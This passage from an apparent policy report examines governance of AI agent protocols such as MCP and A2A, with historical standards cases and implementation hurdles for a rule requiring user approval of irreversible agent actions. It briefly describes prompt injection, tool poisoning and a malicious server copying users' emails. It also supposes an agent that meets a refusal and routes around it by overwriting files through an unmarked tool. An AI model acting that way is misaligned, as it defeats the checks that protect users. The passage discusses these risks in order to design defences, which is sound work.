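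The IETF can also remove a leader mid-term. Twenty qualified participants sign a petition, the organisers draw a recall committee in the same way, and three quarters of its votes (eight of ten if everyone votes) can dismiss the leader. If a member of the steering group held up a standard for approval records without a good reason, the working group could appeal the decision, its supporters could seek a recall, and within two years a new nominating committee would consider whether to reappoint that person. A Lead Maintainer who vetoed the confirmation rule in MCP would face no comparable checks.

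### How open the IETF is in practice

These rules haven't made participation equal. Research that Bucknall and colleagues cite found that the most influential 10% of contributors wrote between 32% and 42% of the drafts of IETF specifications from 2010 to 2019. The figure is hard to judge without a comparable one for other projects, and writing a draft isn't the same as getting it approved. Some concentration is also expected when a few people work full time and others contribute occasionally. But employers pay most of the people who can work full time. Participants formally speak only for themselves, yet a handful of companies employ many of the people who have proposed important protocols, and critics call this corporate capture.

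The researcher Corinne Cath describes a different obstacle in work published in 2026, which Bucknall and colleagues also discuss. Cath argues that "cultural barriers to openness" keep people out even where the rules allow them to participate. Arguments at the IETF can be confrontational, and Cath found that this excludes input from non-profit organisations. A safety researcher who posts a draft about approval prompts has the same formal standing as an engineer from Cisco, but the engineer may have spent ten years learning how these arguments go, and will still be there next year if the first attempt fails. The IETF's appeals and recalls are of limited use to someone who gives up because of hostile emails.

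### Elections at W3C

W3C charges member organisations fees that depend on their size and location. Unlike AAIF, it gives each member one vote in its elections, however much the member pays. Members vote to fill seats on an advisory board and on the Technical Architecture Group, which reviews the design of web standards.

An election is only a check on leaders if enough people stand. For the terms that began in February 2026, W3C had four nominees for four seats on the architecture group, so all four won without a contest. When a W3C group that maintains the organisation's procedures discussed term limits, one participant warned that with few candidates, the limits might leave seats empty, according to W3C's *Minutes* (2026).

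MCP would probably have less trouble finding candidates, because it has so many contributors and their employers are keen to influence the result. But a company with many contributors could vote as a block, so an elected seat in MCP would need something like the IETF's limit on members from the same employer.

### Speed, forking and accountability

Defenders of concentrated control usually argue that a protocol changing this quickly needs a few people who understand the whole design. MCP's record gives this some support. Its maintainers removed sessions from the entire protocol in a single release, a change that a body required to answer every objection might have debated for years. But the need for speed doesn't explain why the arrangement should be permanent. MCP's rules set no end date for the Lead Maintainers' powers, whereas AAIF's start-up veto has one.

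Defenders also say that people who dislike the leadership can leave and take the protocol with them, because MCP's specification has an open licence that lets anyone copy it and develop a rival version, known as a fork. Bucknall and colleagues doubt that this would work at MCP's present size, since the companies best able to support a rival already support MCP through AAIF. They seem to be right about outsiders. A fork that required confirmation would help little unless the popular assistants adopted it, and their makers could more easily add confirmation to MCP. A threat to fork is more credible from a company with popular clients of its own, such as OpenAI or Microsoft, but those companies already have people among the Core Maintainers. Forking also doesn't help someone who has never contributed to the protocol and whose only stake in it is files that an agent might delete.

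Bucknall and colleagues worry that the Lead Maintainers could favour Anthropic's products, hold back features that help competitors, or refuse a security measure that their employer found inconvenient, though the researchers don't claim that anyone has abused these powers. But in January 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI jointly released MCP Apps, an extension that lets tools display interactive pages inside a chat, and it drew on OpenAI's existing design. This is decent evidence that the leadership will work with its largest competitor, but weaker evidence of how a proposal fares when none of the eight companies wants it.

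Whether concentrated control makes a protocol safer is the hardest question to settle. Bucknall and colleagues accept that it might, because leaders with enough authority can impose a security feature that individual developers would put off. MCP's leaders backed the safer method of client registration, which passed quickly, while Anthropic rejected OX Security's proposed limits on local servers. In both cases the outcome followed the leaders' judgement. Concentrated control therefore helps the confirmation rule if Anthropic's maintainers like the rule, but leaves it almost no chance of adoption if they don't.

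To separate these questions, Bucknall and colleagues borrow a distinction that the political scientists Fritz Scharpf and Vivien Schmidt developed for the European Union. Input legitimacy depends on whether the people affected have a say, throughput legitimacy on whether the process is transparent and accountable, and output legitimacy on whether the results serve people's interests. MCP does reasonably well on transparency, because its specification is developed in public, but badly on accountability. Bucknall and colleagues do not judge its results. A confirmation rule imposed by Anthropic might be good for users, yet they might have no way to keep it if Anthropic changed its mind. Even someone who only wants the rule therefore has a practical reason to care about process, because the same two people could later support weakening it.

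### Who has no vote

No civil society group or safety research organisation has a vote on AAIF's board or technical committee. Such groups can join as associates, and some public-interest and research bodies have. TechIntelPro named Consumer Reports, the University of Washington and Sandia National Laboratories among those that joined in May 2026. Associates can take part in working groups and suggest new ones, which may be enough to get a problem discussed.

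A place among MCP's maintainers would be more useful for the confirmation rule. Because MCP gives its roles to individuals, a safety organisation could pay one of its staff to earn one. That person would need two to three months of steady contributions to become a Member, at least six more to become a Maintainer, and normally another six before the Core Maintainers would consider inviting them to join the core group. Security work and documentation count as much as code. A vote on proposals is therefore at least 14 months away and may never come, since the project deliberately keeps the core group small. But a Member can already lead a working group, and a Maintainer can sponsor proposals, so the confirmation rule would have its sponsor. An organisation that can spare someone for nine months would probably gain more from this than from any membership it could buy.

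Chinese companies are also largely missing from the top seats. All eight platinum members are American. Huawei, Lenovo and Alibaba have joined AAIF as gold members, so they share Shopify's vote with at least 18 other companies, and they cannot currently buy a platinum place. But at the IETF, where nobody needs a seat to take part, people from Huawei and other Chinese companies helped start both agentproto and the project on agent gateways.

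That pattern may have several causes. Network companies have worked at the IETF for decades, and their business gives them an interest in gateways and sessions regardless of AAIF's charter. Still, a company that can't get a vote in one body has more reason to build in another, which could lead to two sets of rules for how an agent asks permission.

Huawei has the oddest position in A2A because it has built the protocol into HarmonyOS but had no seat on the steering committee before the move to AAIF. If the committee added a required approval field to A2A, Huawei would have to implement it for all HarmonyOS users without having voted on it. The permanent arrangement due this month could give companies like Huawei a seat if the eight current members decide to admit others.

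## Earlier attempts to write public-interest rules into internet and web standards

Safety researchers without a vote at AAIF are in a similar position to the governments, privacy advocates and publishers who have for decades asked the IETF and W3C for rules that the companies building the software had little reason to want. Some of those rules now run in every major browser, and others never got past the draft stage. Four factors explain much of the difference: whether anyone can see a breach, whether implementers gain by complying, whether a few firms can deploy the rule for everyone, and whether the law backs it.

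### The refusal to design for wiretapping

In 1999 an IETF working group was designing the messages that pass between the parts of an internet telephone switch, and some participants asked whether to include support for wiretapping. Makers of telephone equipment had long built such features, often because the law required them to, but the IETF had never done so. Its steering group moved the question from the working group to the whole organisation.

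The steering group opened the debate that October with a message called *The IETF's position on technology to support legal intercept*. It included the best argument for supporting intercept, that the IETF might make these functions more secure and easier to audit if someone was going to design them anyway. Nearly 500 people joined a mailing list to discuss the question, and 29 spoke at a plenary session in Washington. Few argued strongly for wiretapping features, but a sizeable part of the audience abstained in the show of hands. Wired reported that the debate lasted four months and ran to thousands of messages, according to ICIR's *Papers on the history of interactions*, a list of sources on the episode.

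The IETF (2000) announced in RFC 2804 that it would not consider wiretapping requirements when writing standards. (RFCs are the numbered documents in which it publishes its standards and policies.) Its leaders reasoned that wiretapping laws differ between countries while a standard applies everywhere, and that an interception feature makes a protocol more complex, which almost always makes it less secure. They took no moral position, partly because nobody can detect the morality of an act "on the wire", just as nobody can tell from an MCP call to delete a file whether deleting it is right.

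The IETF's refusal kept interception out of its own standards but not out of equipment. Cisco published its own interception design, which the IETF's policy encouraged because open publication lets other people find flaws. ETSI, a European telecoms standards body, wrote interception standards. A standards body can easily control its own documents, but anyone who wants what it refuses to write can turn to a vendor or another standards body. The misuse the IETF had warned about occurred in 2004 and 2005, when intruders used the interception functions in Vodafone Greece's switches to tap about a hundred phones, including the prime minister's.

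### Duties for the people who write specifications

The IETF has required a security section in its RFCs since the 1990s. At first, many authors met the requirement with a single sentence saying that the memo did not discuss security. In 2003 Eric Rescorla and Brian Korver wrote RFC 3552, a set of guidelines that made this harder to do. Authors must describe which attacks are in scope, which of those the protocol stops, and what risk remains for its users. They must at least consider eavesdropping, replayed messages, and messages that an attacker inserts, deletes or changes in transit.

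The requirement works because reviewers can see when the section is missing or weak, and the steering group can refuse to publish the document. It affects software less directly, since an author can describe a weakness accurately and leave it in. Still, MCP could adopt a similar rule easily, because its proposals already have a place to discuss security implications. Asking authors to state there whether a new feature lets an agent do something irreversible without approval would be a modest request, and the Core Maintainers would see the answer before they vote.

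RFC 8890, which Mark Nottingham wrote for the Internet Architecture Board in 2020, is more ambitious and less effective. It advises the IETF to favour end users when their interests conflict with those of other parties, to consult groups that represent users, and to design systems in which some software, such as a browser, acts on the user's behalf. Nobody can test a finished standard for compliance with this advice, so its use is mainly rhetorical. It also offers little help when both sides can claim to speak for users, as in the dispute over AI crawlers, where one person asks an assistant to read a page and the person who wrote it objects.

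### Mass surveillance and TLS 1.3

In June 2013 newspapers began publishing Edward Snowden's documents on mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency and its partners. The IETF discussed the subject at a plenary that November and agreed on a policy the following May. That policy, *Pervasive Monitoring Is an Attack* (Farrell and Tschofenig, 2014), defines large-scale, indiscriminate surveillance as a technical attack, whatever the motive. The reasoning is that a protocol can't block criminals but admit benevolent watchers, because both do the same things to the traffic. People developing IETF specifications need a good answer if someone asks how they considered pervasive monitoring, though they don't have to write a new section about it.

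The policy had its clearest effect on TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic. Older versions let the client encrypt a secret with the server's long-term key, so anyone who recorded the traffic and obtained that key years later could read it. TLS 1.3, finished in 2018, removed this method. In its usual handshake, the client picks a temporary secret *a* and the server picks *b*. They exchange *gᵃ* and *gᵇ*, where *g* is a public value, and each side computes *gᵃᵇ* and derives the encryption keys from it. An eavesdropper sees *gᵃ* and *gᵇ* but can't feasibly work out *gᵃᵇ*. Because both sides discard their secrets, stealing the server's long-term key later doesn't expose old traffic, a property called forward secrecy. The old method was also removed because cryptographers had found attacks on it.

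Banks objected because many of them gave monitoring equipment a copy of the server's key, which let them inspect traffic inside their own data centres to catch intruders or diagnose faults. In 2016 BITS, the technology arm of a US banking association, asked the TLS working group to keep the old method, and the group declined. Engineers sympathetic to the banks then proposed other ways of allowing inspection, but none won consensus.

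Supporters of inspection took the work to ETSI, which published a variant of TLS 1.3 in late 2018. In this variant, the server uses the same *b* for many connections and gives a copy to the monitoring equipment, which can compute *gᵃᵇ* from the *gᵃ* in any recorded handshake. An ordinary TLS 1.3 client can connect to such a server without detecting the reuse, although one that kept records might detect the repeated *gᵇ*. ETSI first called the variant eTLS, but renamed it Enterprise Transport Security after the IETF objected to the name.

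The stricter design prevailed on the public web. A few browser makers and large hosting companies turned on TLS 1.3, and their users got forward secrecy without doing anything. Farrell and Tschofenig had acknowledged that the IETF doesn't control deployment, but it didn't need that control here because TLS 1.3 also made connections quicker to set up, which gave those companies a commercial reason to switch.

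If MCP required approvals, companies that disliked them could likewise write a variant without them. The foundation could at least use its trademark rights to stop them from calling the variant MCP.

### Do Not Track

In 2009 the researchers Christopher Soghoian and Sid Stamm built a prototype browser add-on that let users ask sites and advertisers not to track them, using a short header attached to every web request. The US Federal Trade Commission backed the idea in 2010. Firefox shipped the feature in 2011, and the other large browsers followed. W3C took on the harder job of defining how sites should respond to the header.

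Its working group, which began that September, included browser makers, advertising companies and privacy advocates. They never agreed on what "tracking" meant. The advocates wanted companies to stop collecting the data, while the advertisers would generally agree only to stop using it to choose ads. Early in 2012 the Digital Advertising Alliance, a trade group, promised to honour the signal. A few months later Microsoft announced that Internet Explorer 10 would send it by default. Advertisers replied that a setting nobody had chosen was no evidence of what users wanted. One of the specification's editors changed the Apache web server to ignore the signal from that browser. The alliance left the working group in September 2013.

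W3C closed the group in January 2019 because too few companies had deployed the specification. Apple removed the setting from Safari that year because trackers could use the signal to help recognise a browser. Mozilla dropped the setting from Firefox in 2025.

Do Not Track did badly on all the questions that matter here. Users couldn't see what advertisers did with their data, advertisers lost money by complying, browser makers could send the signal but couldn't carry out the request, and no US law required anyone to obey it. Its successor, Global Privacy Control, is also just a header, but California treats it as a binding request not to sell or share the user's data. In 2022 the cosmetics chain Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle state allegations that included ignoring the signal.

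The confirmation rule could face a similar dispute over defaults. A client could have an "always allow" setting and report every call as approved. If that setting were on by default, server operators would have better reason to distrust the reported approvals than advertisers had to distrust Internet Explorer's signal. The rule should therefore require clients to distinguish approval of a particular call from a standing permission, and to report who gave the standing permission and when.

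### Copy protection without cover for researchers

Encrypted Media Extensions (EME) is a browser interface for playing copy-protected video. A web page uses it to pass an encrypted film to a decryption module, which is usually closed software, and to fetch the key from a licence server. Google, Microsoft and Netflix proposed it to W3C in 2012.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, opposed the work and lost, then proposed a compromise. US law can make it illegal to break copy protection, even to look for security flaws, so EFF wanted W3C's members to promise not to use such laws against people doing legitimate work such as security research. Breaches would have been easy to spot, because lawsuits are public. But companies would have given up the ability to bring these suits and received nothing in return, and the members never agreed on the promise.

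Tim Berners-Lee, then W3C's director, approved EME in July 2017 over the objections. EFF gathered enough support to force an appeal, the first in W3C's history. In the vote, 108 members backed the decision, 57 opposed it and 20 abstained. W3C published the standard that September without the promise, and EFF resigned.

By then the major browsers had already shipped EME, and video services depended on it. If W3C had refused, the interface would have stayed in place without W3C's name. EFF would have had more bargaining power if members had made the promise a condition of starting the work. Supporters of the confirmation rule can still act that early on some of MCP's extensions, including the one for file transfer.

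### How far AI crawlers follow robots.txt

The oldest voluntary signal on the web is robots.txt, a file in which a site lists the pages that crawlers may fetch. Martijn Koster proposed it in 1994, and crawler developers used it for 28 years before the IETF published it as RFC 9309. RFC 9309 warns that the rules are not access authorisation. Search engines mostly obeyed them anyway because they wanted to keep their access to sites, and sites wanted the visitors that search engines sent.

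AI companies have less to offer websites, because people who get an answer from an assistant seldom click through to the source. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) cites earlier research finding that the major AI crawlers generally respected robots.txt, but newer measurements are more mixed.

*Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025) describes an experiment on one institution's website. The researchers installed four versions of the site's robots.txt file for two weeks each. The site's normal file served as the baseline. Of the other three, one set a 30-second wait between pages, one restricted most bots to one part of the site, and one banned most bots altogether. The table gives average compliance, weighted by how often each bot visited.

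| Type of bot | Wait 30 seconds | One part of the site only | Stay out |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI assistants | 91% | 13% | 100% |
| AI data scrapers | 56% | 35% | 77% |
| AI search crawlers | 90% | 67% | 35% |
| Browsers running without a screen | 4% | 28% | 1% |
| Average for all types, including others | 62% | 31% | 26% |

On average, the bots complied less with stricter requests. Part of that pattern comes from the method, since many bots already left 30 seconds between pages and a bot that came only once counted as having waited. The figures for AI assistants vary so much that they probably reflect which bots visited in each fortnight. The researchers also had to rely on the names the bots gave, which anyone can fake.

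TollBit, a company that sells paywalls for bots and so benefits from alarming numbers, has data from many more sites. In the last quarter of 2025, 30% of AI bot scrapes violated explicit robots.txt rules, according to Digiday's *In Graphic Detail*. For ChatGPT-User, the bot that fetches pages when a ChatGPT user asks a question, the share was 42%. In the first half of 2026, ChatGPT-User reached forbidden pages on nearly half of the European sites that named it in their rules, according to TollBit data covered in Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT's Fetch Bot*.

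OpenAI doesn't regard this as a breach. It argues that a person asked for the page, so robots.txt may not apply. Perplexity gives the same reason for generally ignoring the file, whereas Anthropic says all its bots respect it.

*Fetch, Read, Reuse* (Chen, Canini and colleagues, 2026) tested this between September and November by asking AI services questions about pages on websites the researchers controlled. Anthropic's fetcher had read robots.txt in the hour before 99.9% of its page requests. OpenAI's fetcher never requested the file, and the researchers could not attribute any requests for it to xAI's fetcher. The sites allowed every crawler, so the test could not show whether any fetcher would request a forbidden page. But a fetcher that never reads robots.txt can follow its rules only if it gets them some other way.

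xAI's fetcher also presented itself as an ordinary web browser and sent requests from more than a thousand networks. Chen and colleagues could recognise it only because they had put a unique tag in each web address. A normal site owner, without such tags, would have had trouble telling that an AI service had visited at all.

Client developers could easily make OpenAI's argument about MCP. If a user has told an assistant to clear out last year's draft invoices, a developer might say that the instruction was the approval. To rule this out, the confirmation rule should require that the user either approve the action after the model has chosen the tool and its arguments, or agree beforehand to limits that the action stays within.

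### The AIPREF group and the companies that went ahead

Site owners can use robots.txt to ask crawlers to stay away, but they can't use it to allow indexing while refusing AI training. The IETF's AIPREF group began work in early 2025 to fill that gap. Its charter, *AI Preferences (aipref)*, calls for a vocabulary of preferences and ways to attach them to content. Flanagan points out that the group isn't trying to enforce the preferences or check whether AI systems respect them.

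Agreement has been slow even on that limited job. The group had planned to finish around August 2025. Its last call failed, and slides from the IETF's Montreal meeting in November gave a new target of August 2026. The main dispute was over uses other than training, such as reading a page to answer a user's question. Open Future (2026) calls two positions on this irreconcilable. According to the IETF's minutes, one of the chairs said at a March 2026 meeting that the group had removed many of the contentious terms but made little progress between its in-person meetings.

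The August target passed without a standard. By then the group had a draft, *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences*, with two categories, training and search. In it, Keller and Thomson (2026) caution that the text does not yet reflect consensus. They also write that the specification does not ensure that anyone follows a preference, and that "Preferences are not a security mechanism."

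On 30 October Kevin Kelley of Anthropic posted a separate proposal, *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, to the IETF. It uses the existing robots.txt format. A site adds a group of rules addressed to `__usage_ai-training` in place of a crawler's name, and lists the pages it doesn't want AI companies to train on. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the same day that they planned to support it. The proposal had no formal standing at the IETF, and the working group hadn't discussed it. In *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*, Cooper (2026) expects that it may become the de facto standard anyway, because the four companies include the largest providers of both search and AI.

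Alex Springer of SPUR, a coalition of publishers, said in Digiday's *WTF is the AI training opt-out policy token?* that the companies were using their combined influence to force through a standard that fell far short of what content owners needed. Cooper also finds it notable that the proposal has no equivalent preference for search, though the group had provisionally agreed on most of a definition.

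The companies' commitments also differ. Anthropic has begun implementing the signal, OpenAI says it will follow in the coming months, Microsoft starts on 1 February 2027, and Google is aiming for 2027. TechRadar's *Google and Microsoft among those signing up to OpenAI's plan* notes that OpenAI describes its commitment as covering "foundational generative AI training", which sounds narrower than the working group's definition. Google plans to apply the opt-out to the use of pages in Gemini apps' answers as well, unless the site sets Google's own control separately. Search Engine Journal's *Google, Microsoft & OpenAI Plan To Honor Shared AI Training Opt-Out* explains that existing robots.txt files don't count as an opt-out, even if they ban all crawlers, so every site owner who wants to opt out has to add the new lines.

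Site owners will not be able to check whether companies follow the new signal, because server logs record that a crawler fetched a page but not whether a company later trained on it. Do Not Track had the same weakness. The new signal has better prospects because four firms can apply it to much of the market, and because most of the largest American and European model developers have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which commits them to follow machine-readable preferences.

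### The cases compared

| Rule | Is a breach visible? | Do implementers gain? | Can a few firms deploy it for everyone? | Is law behind it? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No wiretapping features (RFC 2804) | Yes, in the standard | Yes, through simpler designs | The IETF could apply it to its own standards | No, many laws required wiretapping | Others built the features |
| Security sections (RFC 3552) | Yes, to reviewers | Yes, they can't publish otherwise | The steering group can | No | Routine |
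| Forward secrecy in TLS 1.3 | Mostly | Yes on the web, no for banks inspecting traffic | Yes | Mostly no | Widespread, with a weaker variant at ETSI |
| End users first (RFC 8890) | Rarely | Unclear | No | No | Used mainly in argument |
| Do Not Track | No | No | No, advertisers had to act | No | Abandoned |
| Promise not to sue researchers over EME | Yes | No | The members most likely to sue could | No | Never adopted |
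| robots.txt | Yes, unless the bot hides its identity | Search engines yes, AI fetchers less | Partly | Uncertain | Mixed compliance |
| Training opt-out | No | A little | Yes, for much of the market | Partly, in the EU | Not yet fully in force |

Whether a rule succeeds seems to depend most on whether the companies that must follow it benefit from it. The promise over EME would have been easy to monitor, but it failed because the companies that had to make it stood to lose. TLS 1.3 spread with little legal pressure because browser makers and hosting companies wanted it. These incentives can also change over time. The wording of robots.txt has barely changed since search engines made it a success, but AI companies have found more reasons to ignore it.

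Where implementers lose by complying, law looks like the best substitute. The change from Do Not Track to Global Privacy Control is the closest thing here to a controlled comparison, because the two signals are technically so similar. However, the later signal also has a narrower and clearer meaning, so the comparison is imperfect.

### How the confirmation rule does on the four questions

| Version | Is a breach visible? | Do implementers gain? | Can a few firms deploy it for everyone? | Is law behind it? |
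|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory prompt | To an attentive user, but not to the server | A little, from users' trust | Yes, the makers of the main assistants | Not specifically |
| Required approval field | A missing field is, a false one isn't | Yes, if servers refuse calls without it | Only for clients, because each server must check the field | Not specifically |
| Signed approval | Yes, to the server | Yes, if servers refuse calls without it | No, it also needs servers, phones and browsers | Not specifically, outside payments |

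A compulsory prompt most resembles robots.txt in its early years. A handful of companies could quickly make it normal, and they would probably comply while their customers liked it. If companies began competing to offer agents that finish long jobs without interrupting anyone, those that kept the prompt would start to lose customers, and the protocol would have no way to enforce it.

The required field changes that calculation if enough server operators insist on it, much as browsers have to support whatever TLS version servers require. But no operator wants to be the first to turn away popular assistants. The first will probably be those with something valuable to protect and customers who can't easily leave, such as accounting and document-storage companies. Supporters would do well to sign up several of them before the vote on the proposal.

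Signed approval has the best evidence behind it but is the hardest to deploy. These cases suggest starting with one industry that already bears the cost of unauthorised actions, as FIDO is doing with payments.

### Where the comparison with agents is weak

These cases are a handful of well-known disputes, and the four questions fit them partly because the questions were chosen with hindsight. The questions can show where a proposal is vulnerable, but not how likely it is to succeed.

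The conflict of interest is also milder for the confirmation rule than in most of these cases. Advertisers profited from the tracking that users wanted to stop, but nobody profits when an assistant deletes the wrong invoices. The user will probably notice and blame the developer. That gives developers a reason to prevent accidents, though perhaps by training better models instead of adding confirmation prompts.

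MCP's maintainers also have more control over running software than the IETF had over web servers or W3C over advertisers. Their project publishes the software kits, and their employers make several of the main clients. A rule, good or bad, could therefore spread through MCP much faster than TLS 1.3 spread through the web.

The most serious difference is in the software at the ends of the connection. The threat model in RFC 3552 assumes that an attacker may control the network but that the two communicating systems have not been compromised. That assumption often fails for agents, since a hidden instruction in a document can make the user's assistant act against the user. Bucknall and colleagues add that developers update the underlying models so often that the weaknesses change within months. A browser that follows TLS 1.3 does the same thing on every connection. Unlike the software covered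 by the older rules, an agent that meets a refusal may look for another way to finish the job, perhaps by overwriting the invoices with blank files through a tool that nobody marked as destructive.

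## Getting an adopted rule implemented

Suppose MCP's maintainers accept the confirmation rule and publish it as a MUST in September 2027, which by itself changes no running software. Many developers build clients and servers with a software development kit (SDK) rather than directly from the specification, so they inherit whatever the SDK's maintainers included or left out. Whether the rule is implemented then depends on default settings, tests, registries and how long old versions keep working, and different people control each of these.

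| Mechanism | MCP today | Who controls it in MCP | A2A today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development kits | Ten official kits | Each kit's maintainers | Six kits within the project |
| Default settings | Vary by kit and application | Kit maintainers for the code, application developers for prompts | Same division |
| Conformance tests | A public test suite | A separate testing project | An integration testing kit |
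| Registry | An official one, in preview | A registry working group | Operators publish their own agent cards |
| Certification | Grades for official kits, not finished products | The SDK Working Group | No established scheme |
| Retirement of old versions | At least twelve months' notice | Core Maintainers | Kits for version 1.0 can still handle 0.3 |

### Grades for development kits

Model Context Protocol's *SDKs* sorts the ten official SDKs into three tiers. TypeScript, Python, C# and Go are in Tier 1, Java and Rust in Tier 2, and Swift, Ruby, PHP and Kotlin in Tier 3. Under Model Context Protocol's *SDK Tiers*, a Tier 1 SDK must pass every applicable test and support new features before a specification is released. A Tier 2 SDK must pass 80% of applicable tests and add new features within six months. Tier 3 has no minimum pass rate or deadline. According to Model Context Protocol, the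 SDK Working Group can demote an SDK whose tests fail for four weeks in a row, but it has no authority over SDKs from outside the project.

If the confirmation rule were in the core protocol, a TypeScript developer could therefore have the code on release day, while a Java developer might wait until spring and a Kotlin developer might wait indefinitely. Kits would be less likely to support an extension, because no tier requires it. A kit could keep the top grade without implementing confirmation, so supporters who start with an extension should expect to write the code themselves.

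A single grade can also hide a large gap between a kit's server and client sides. Model Context Protocol's *SDK Tier Target (SEP-1730)* reports an August 2026 audit of the PHP kit. The server side passed all 67 tests, but the client side passed only 10 of 50, mostly because it failed 38 of the 39 scored authorisation tests. The maintainers had openly listed those failures beforehand. The PHP client would give very little support to someone who wanted to build signed approvals on it.

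A2A's kits also reach new versions at different times. The JavaScript kit reached version 1.0 on 22 July 2026, four months after the specification froze, and Ghumare advises developers to plan around that delay.

### What the conformance tests miss

MCP's tests became available on 23 January 2026, a month before the first grades were due, according to Model Context Protocol. Newer proposals need tests before they become final, but Model Context Protocol did not apply this requirement to older ones, so an older MUST may still have no test. New tests don't affect a kit's grade until the next assessment includes them. A test also doesn't count while a suite maintainer has it marked as disputed, so a long argument over what "approved" means could leave the confirmation rule ungraded.

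Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MCPGuard*, checked how much the tests catch. They compared the machine-readable part of the specification, which defines each field, with the code that the Python and TypeScript kits use to validate messages. For rules written in ordinary prose, they had a language model search the code for missing checks and then reviewed the candidates in context. They confirmed 13 gaps in the Python kit and 19 in the TypeScript kit, although both kits had passed all 42 official checks that applied to them.

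Most of the gaps were missing checks on individual fields. For example, the specification limits one preference setting to values between 0 and 1, but the Python kit accepted 1001. Many such errors are probably harmless, but they spread to public servers. Two of the gaps involved malformed web addresses, and all 32 public servers that completed a connection in the researchers' test accepted both.

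The official tests missed these gaps partly because they observe a running client or server from outside. Testers' own kits may also stop them from building the invalid message that would expose the fault. Sun and colleagues examined version 1 of both kits, and the July specification came with version 2 of each, so some of these gaps may have been fixed, but the problem with the testing method remains. A test for the approval field has to construct bad calls by hand, because a suite that sends only well-formed calls would also pass a server that never checks the field.

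Optional rules get less consistent treatment. In *Compatibility at a Cost*, Yang, Bai and Lu (2026) counted 275 clauses in a mid-2025 version of the specification, of which only 59 were MUSTs that applied to everyone. Their automated analysis found more than a thousand cases where one of the ten official kits didn't implement a clause. About one in seven of these findings was wrong, and a kit that skips a SHOULD hasn't necessarily broken a rule. But accepting a SHOULD for confirmation as a compromise risks uneven implementation. The TypeScript kit followed the specification's recommendation to notify clients when a server's list of tools changed, while the Python kit didn't.

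### The official registry

A registry could in principle refuse to list servers that break the rule. The official MCP registry launched as a preview on 8 September 2025 (Model Context Protocol, 2025), and its documentation still describes it as a preview. It stores each server's name, where to find it and how to start it, but not its code. Other directories copy these entries.

Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry* requires publishers to prove that they control the GitHub account or internet domain in a server's name. The registry leaves security scanning to the services that host the code and to the directories that copy its entries. Gooding's (2025) *MCP Community Begins Work on Official MCP Metaregistry* quotes the maintainer Tadas Antanavicius as deferring source code scanning and countermeasures against tool poisoning until after the first version. In tool poisoning, a tool's description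 contains hidden instructions to the model.

Moderation mostly happens after publication. Anyone can report a server, and the maintainers can then remove it. Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry Moderation Policy* calls for removing illegal content, malware, spam and servers that don't work. It explicitly leaves in place buggy servers and those with security vulnerabilities, and advises users to assume "minimal-to-no moderation". A removed server's entry normally stays available with its status set to "deleted", so a directory that copied the entry has to check for the change and act on it.

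A server that deleted files without checking for approval would therefore probably stay listed. The registry could still help by publishing each server's test results. But according to Model Context Protocol, ranking servers is outside the registry group's remit, so any pressure on developers would have to come from the directories that use the registry's data, including those run by large AI companies.

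Verifying a publisher's identity doesn't show whether the publisher deserves trust. Bucknall and colleagues describe an unofficial MCP server for the email service Postmark that built up trust over 15 versions before its publisher added a hidden function that copied users' emails to an outsider. A check on the publisher's name could have shown that the publisher wasn't Postmark, but not that the next update would be malicious. A confirmation prompt wouldn't have helped much either, because the user would have approved an ordinary email to the intended recipient. Protecting users against this kind of betrayal requires checking each new version.

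### How HTTPS became normal

Older internet protocols show that a sound security feature can take many years to come into wide use. HTTPS, which encrypts the connection between a browser and a website, became a standard in 2000. For years, websites used it mainly on payment pages, where the card industry required it. Bucknall and colleagues report that in 2017, half of the most popular websites still used unencrypted connections by default. To switch, a site needed a certificate, a file that lets browsers confirm they have reached the right domain. Certificates cost money, and even experienced administrators found them difficult to install.

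Three changes led most websites to adopt HTTPS. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate issuer that opened to the public in December 2015, made certificates free and automated most of the work. The US government required all federal websites to support HTTPS by the end of 2016. Browsers also began to warn visitors about unencrypted sites, and from July 2018 Chrome labelled every such page "Not secure". By Google's figures, HTTPS rose from between 30% and 45% of page loads in Chrome in 2015 to at least 95% by about 2020, and has stayed near that level since.

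It's hard to separate the effects, because the changes overlapped. The mandate applied directly only to federal sites, and half of the popular sites were still unencrypted by default after its deadline had passed. Free certificates removed the best excuse for delay but gave site owners no new reason to act. The warnings gave them one, because visitors could now see the problem. But the warnings would have been much harder to justify if small sites had still had to pay for certificates.

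Other additions have had less help. IPv6 was designed mainly to provide more internet addresses, not better security, but it faced the same problem of persuading everyone to switch. The table's figures for IPv6, DNSSEC and RPKI come from Bucknall and colleagues.

| Addition | Purpose | Standardised | Use by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTTPS | Encrypts web traffic | 2000 | Nearly all page loads in Chrome |
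| IPv6 | Provides far more internet addresses | 1998 | About 50% of users |
| DNSSEC | Signs the records that link domain names to addresses | 2005 | Under 10% |
| RPKI | Helps networks check who may announce a block of addresses | 2012 | About 50% coverage, reached only recently |

IPv6 doesn't work directly with IPv4, so early adopters had to pay to run both. With DNSSEC, signing a domain's records protects visitors only if the systems that look up those records check the signatures, and operators of those systems have little reason to check while few domains sign. Adoption of the approval field could stall for the same reason, with clients not sending it because servers don't request it.

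Bucknall and colleagues suggest three equivalents for agent protocols: free automated scanning and certification of servers, kits that warn users about unverified servers, and large customers or government agencies that require verification. They add that none of these helps until the specification defines the relevant security feature. For the confirmation rule, the closest equivalent of a free certificate would be a ready-made approval screen in every client kit and a ready-made check in every server kit, both on by default.

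The comparison with Let's Encrypt is weaker for certification. Its certificates are cheap because a computer can confirm in seconds that someone controls a domain, which is about as much as the MCP registry checks now. Certifying that a server refuses unapproved deletions would require testing its behaviour, both initially and after each update. Warnings may also work less well with agents, because the user may not be there to see them.

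### Retiring old versions

An old version can stay in use even when the new one is excellent. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) waits at least twelve months before removing a deprecated feature. MCP's *Deprecation policy*, which covers the PHP kit, explains that removal needs a separate proposal. The Core Maintainers can also postpone removal further, according to MCP. Servers may still have the feature after it is removed from the specification.

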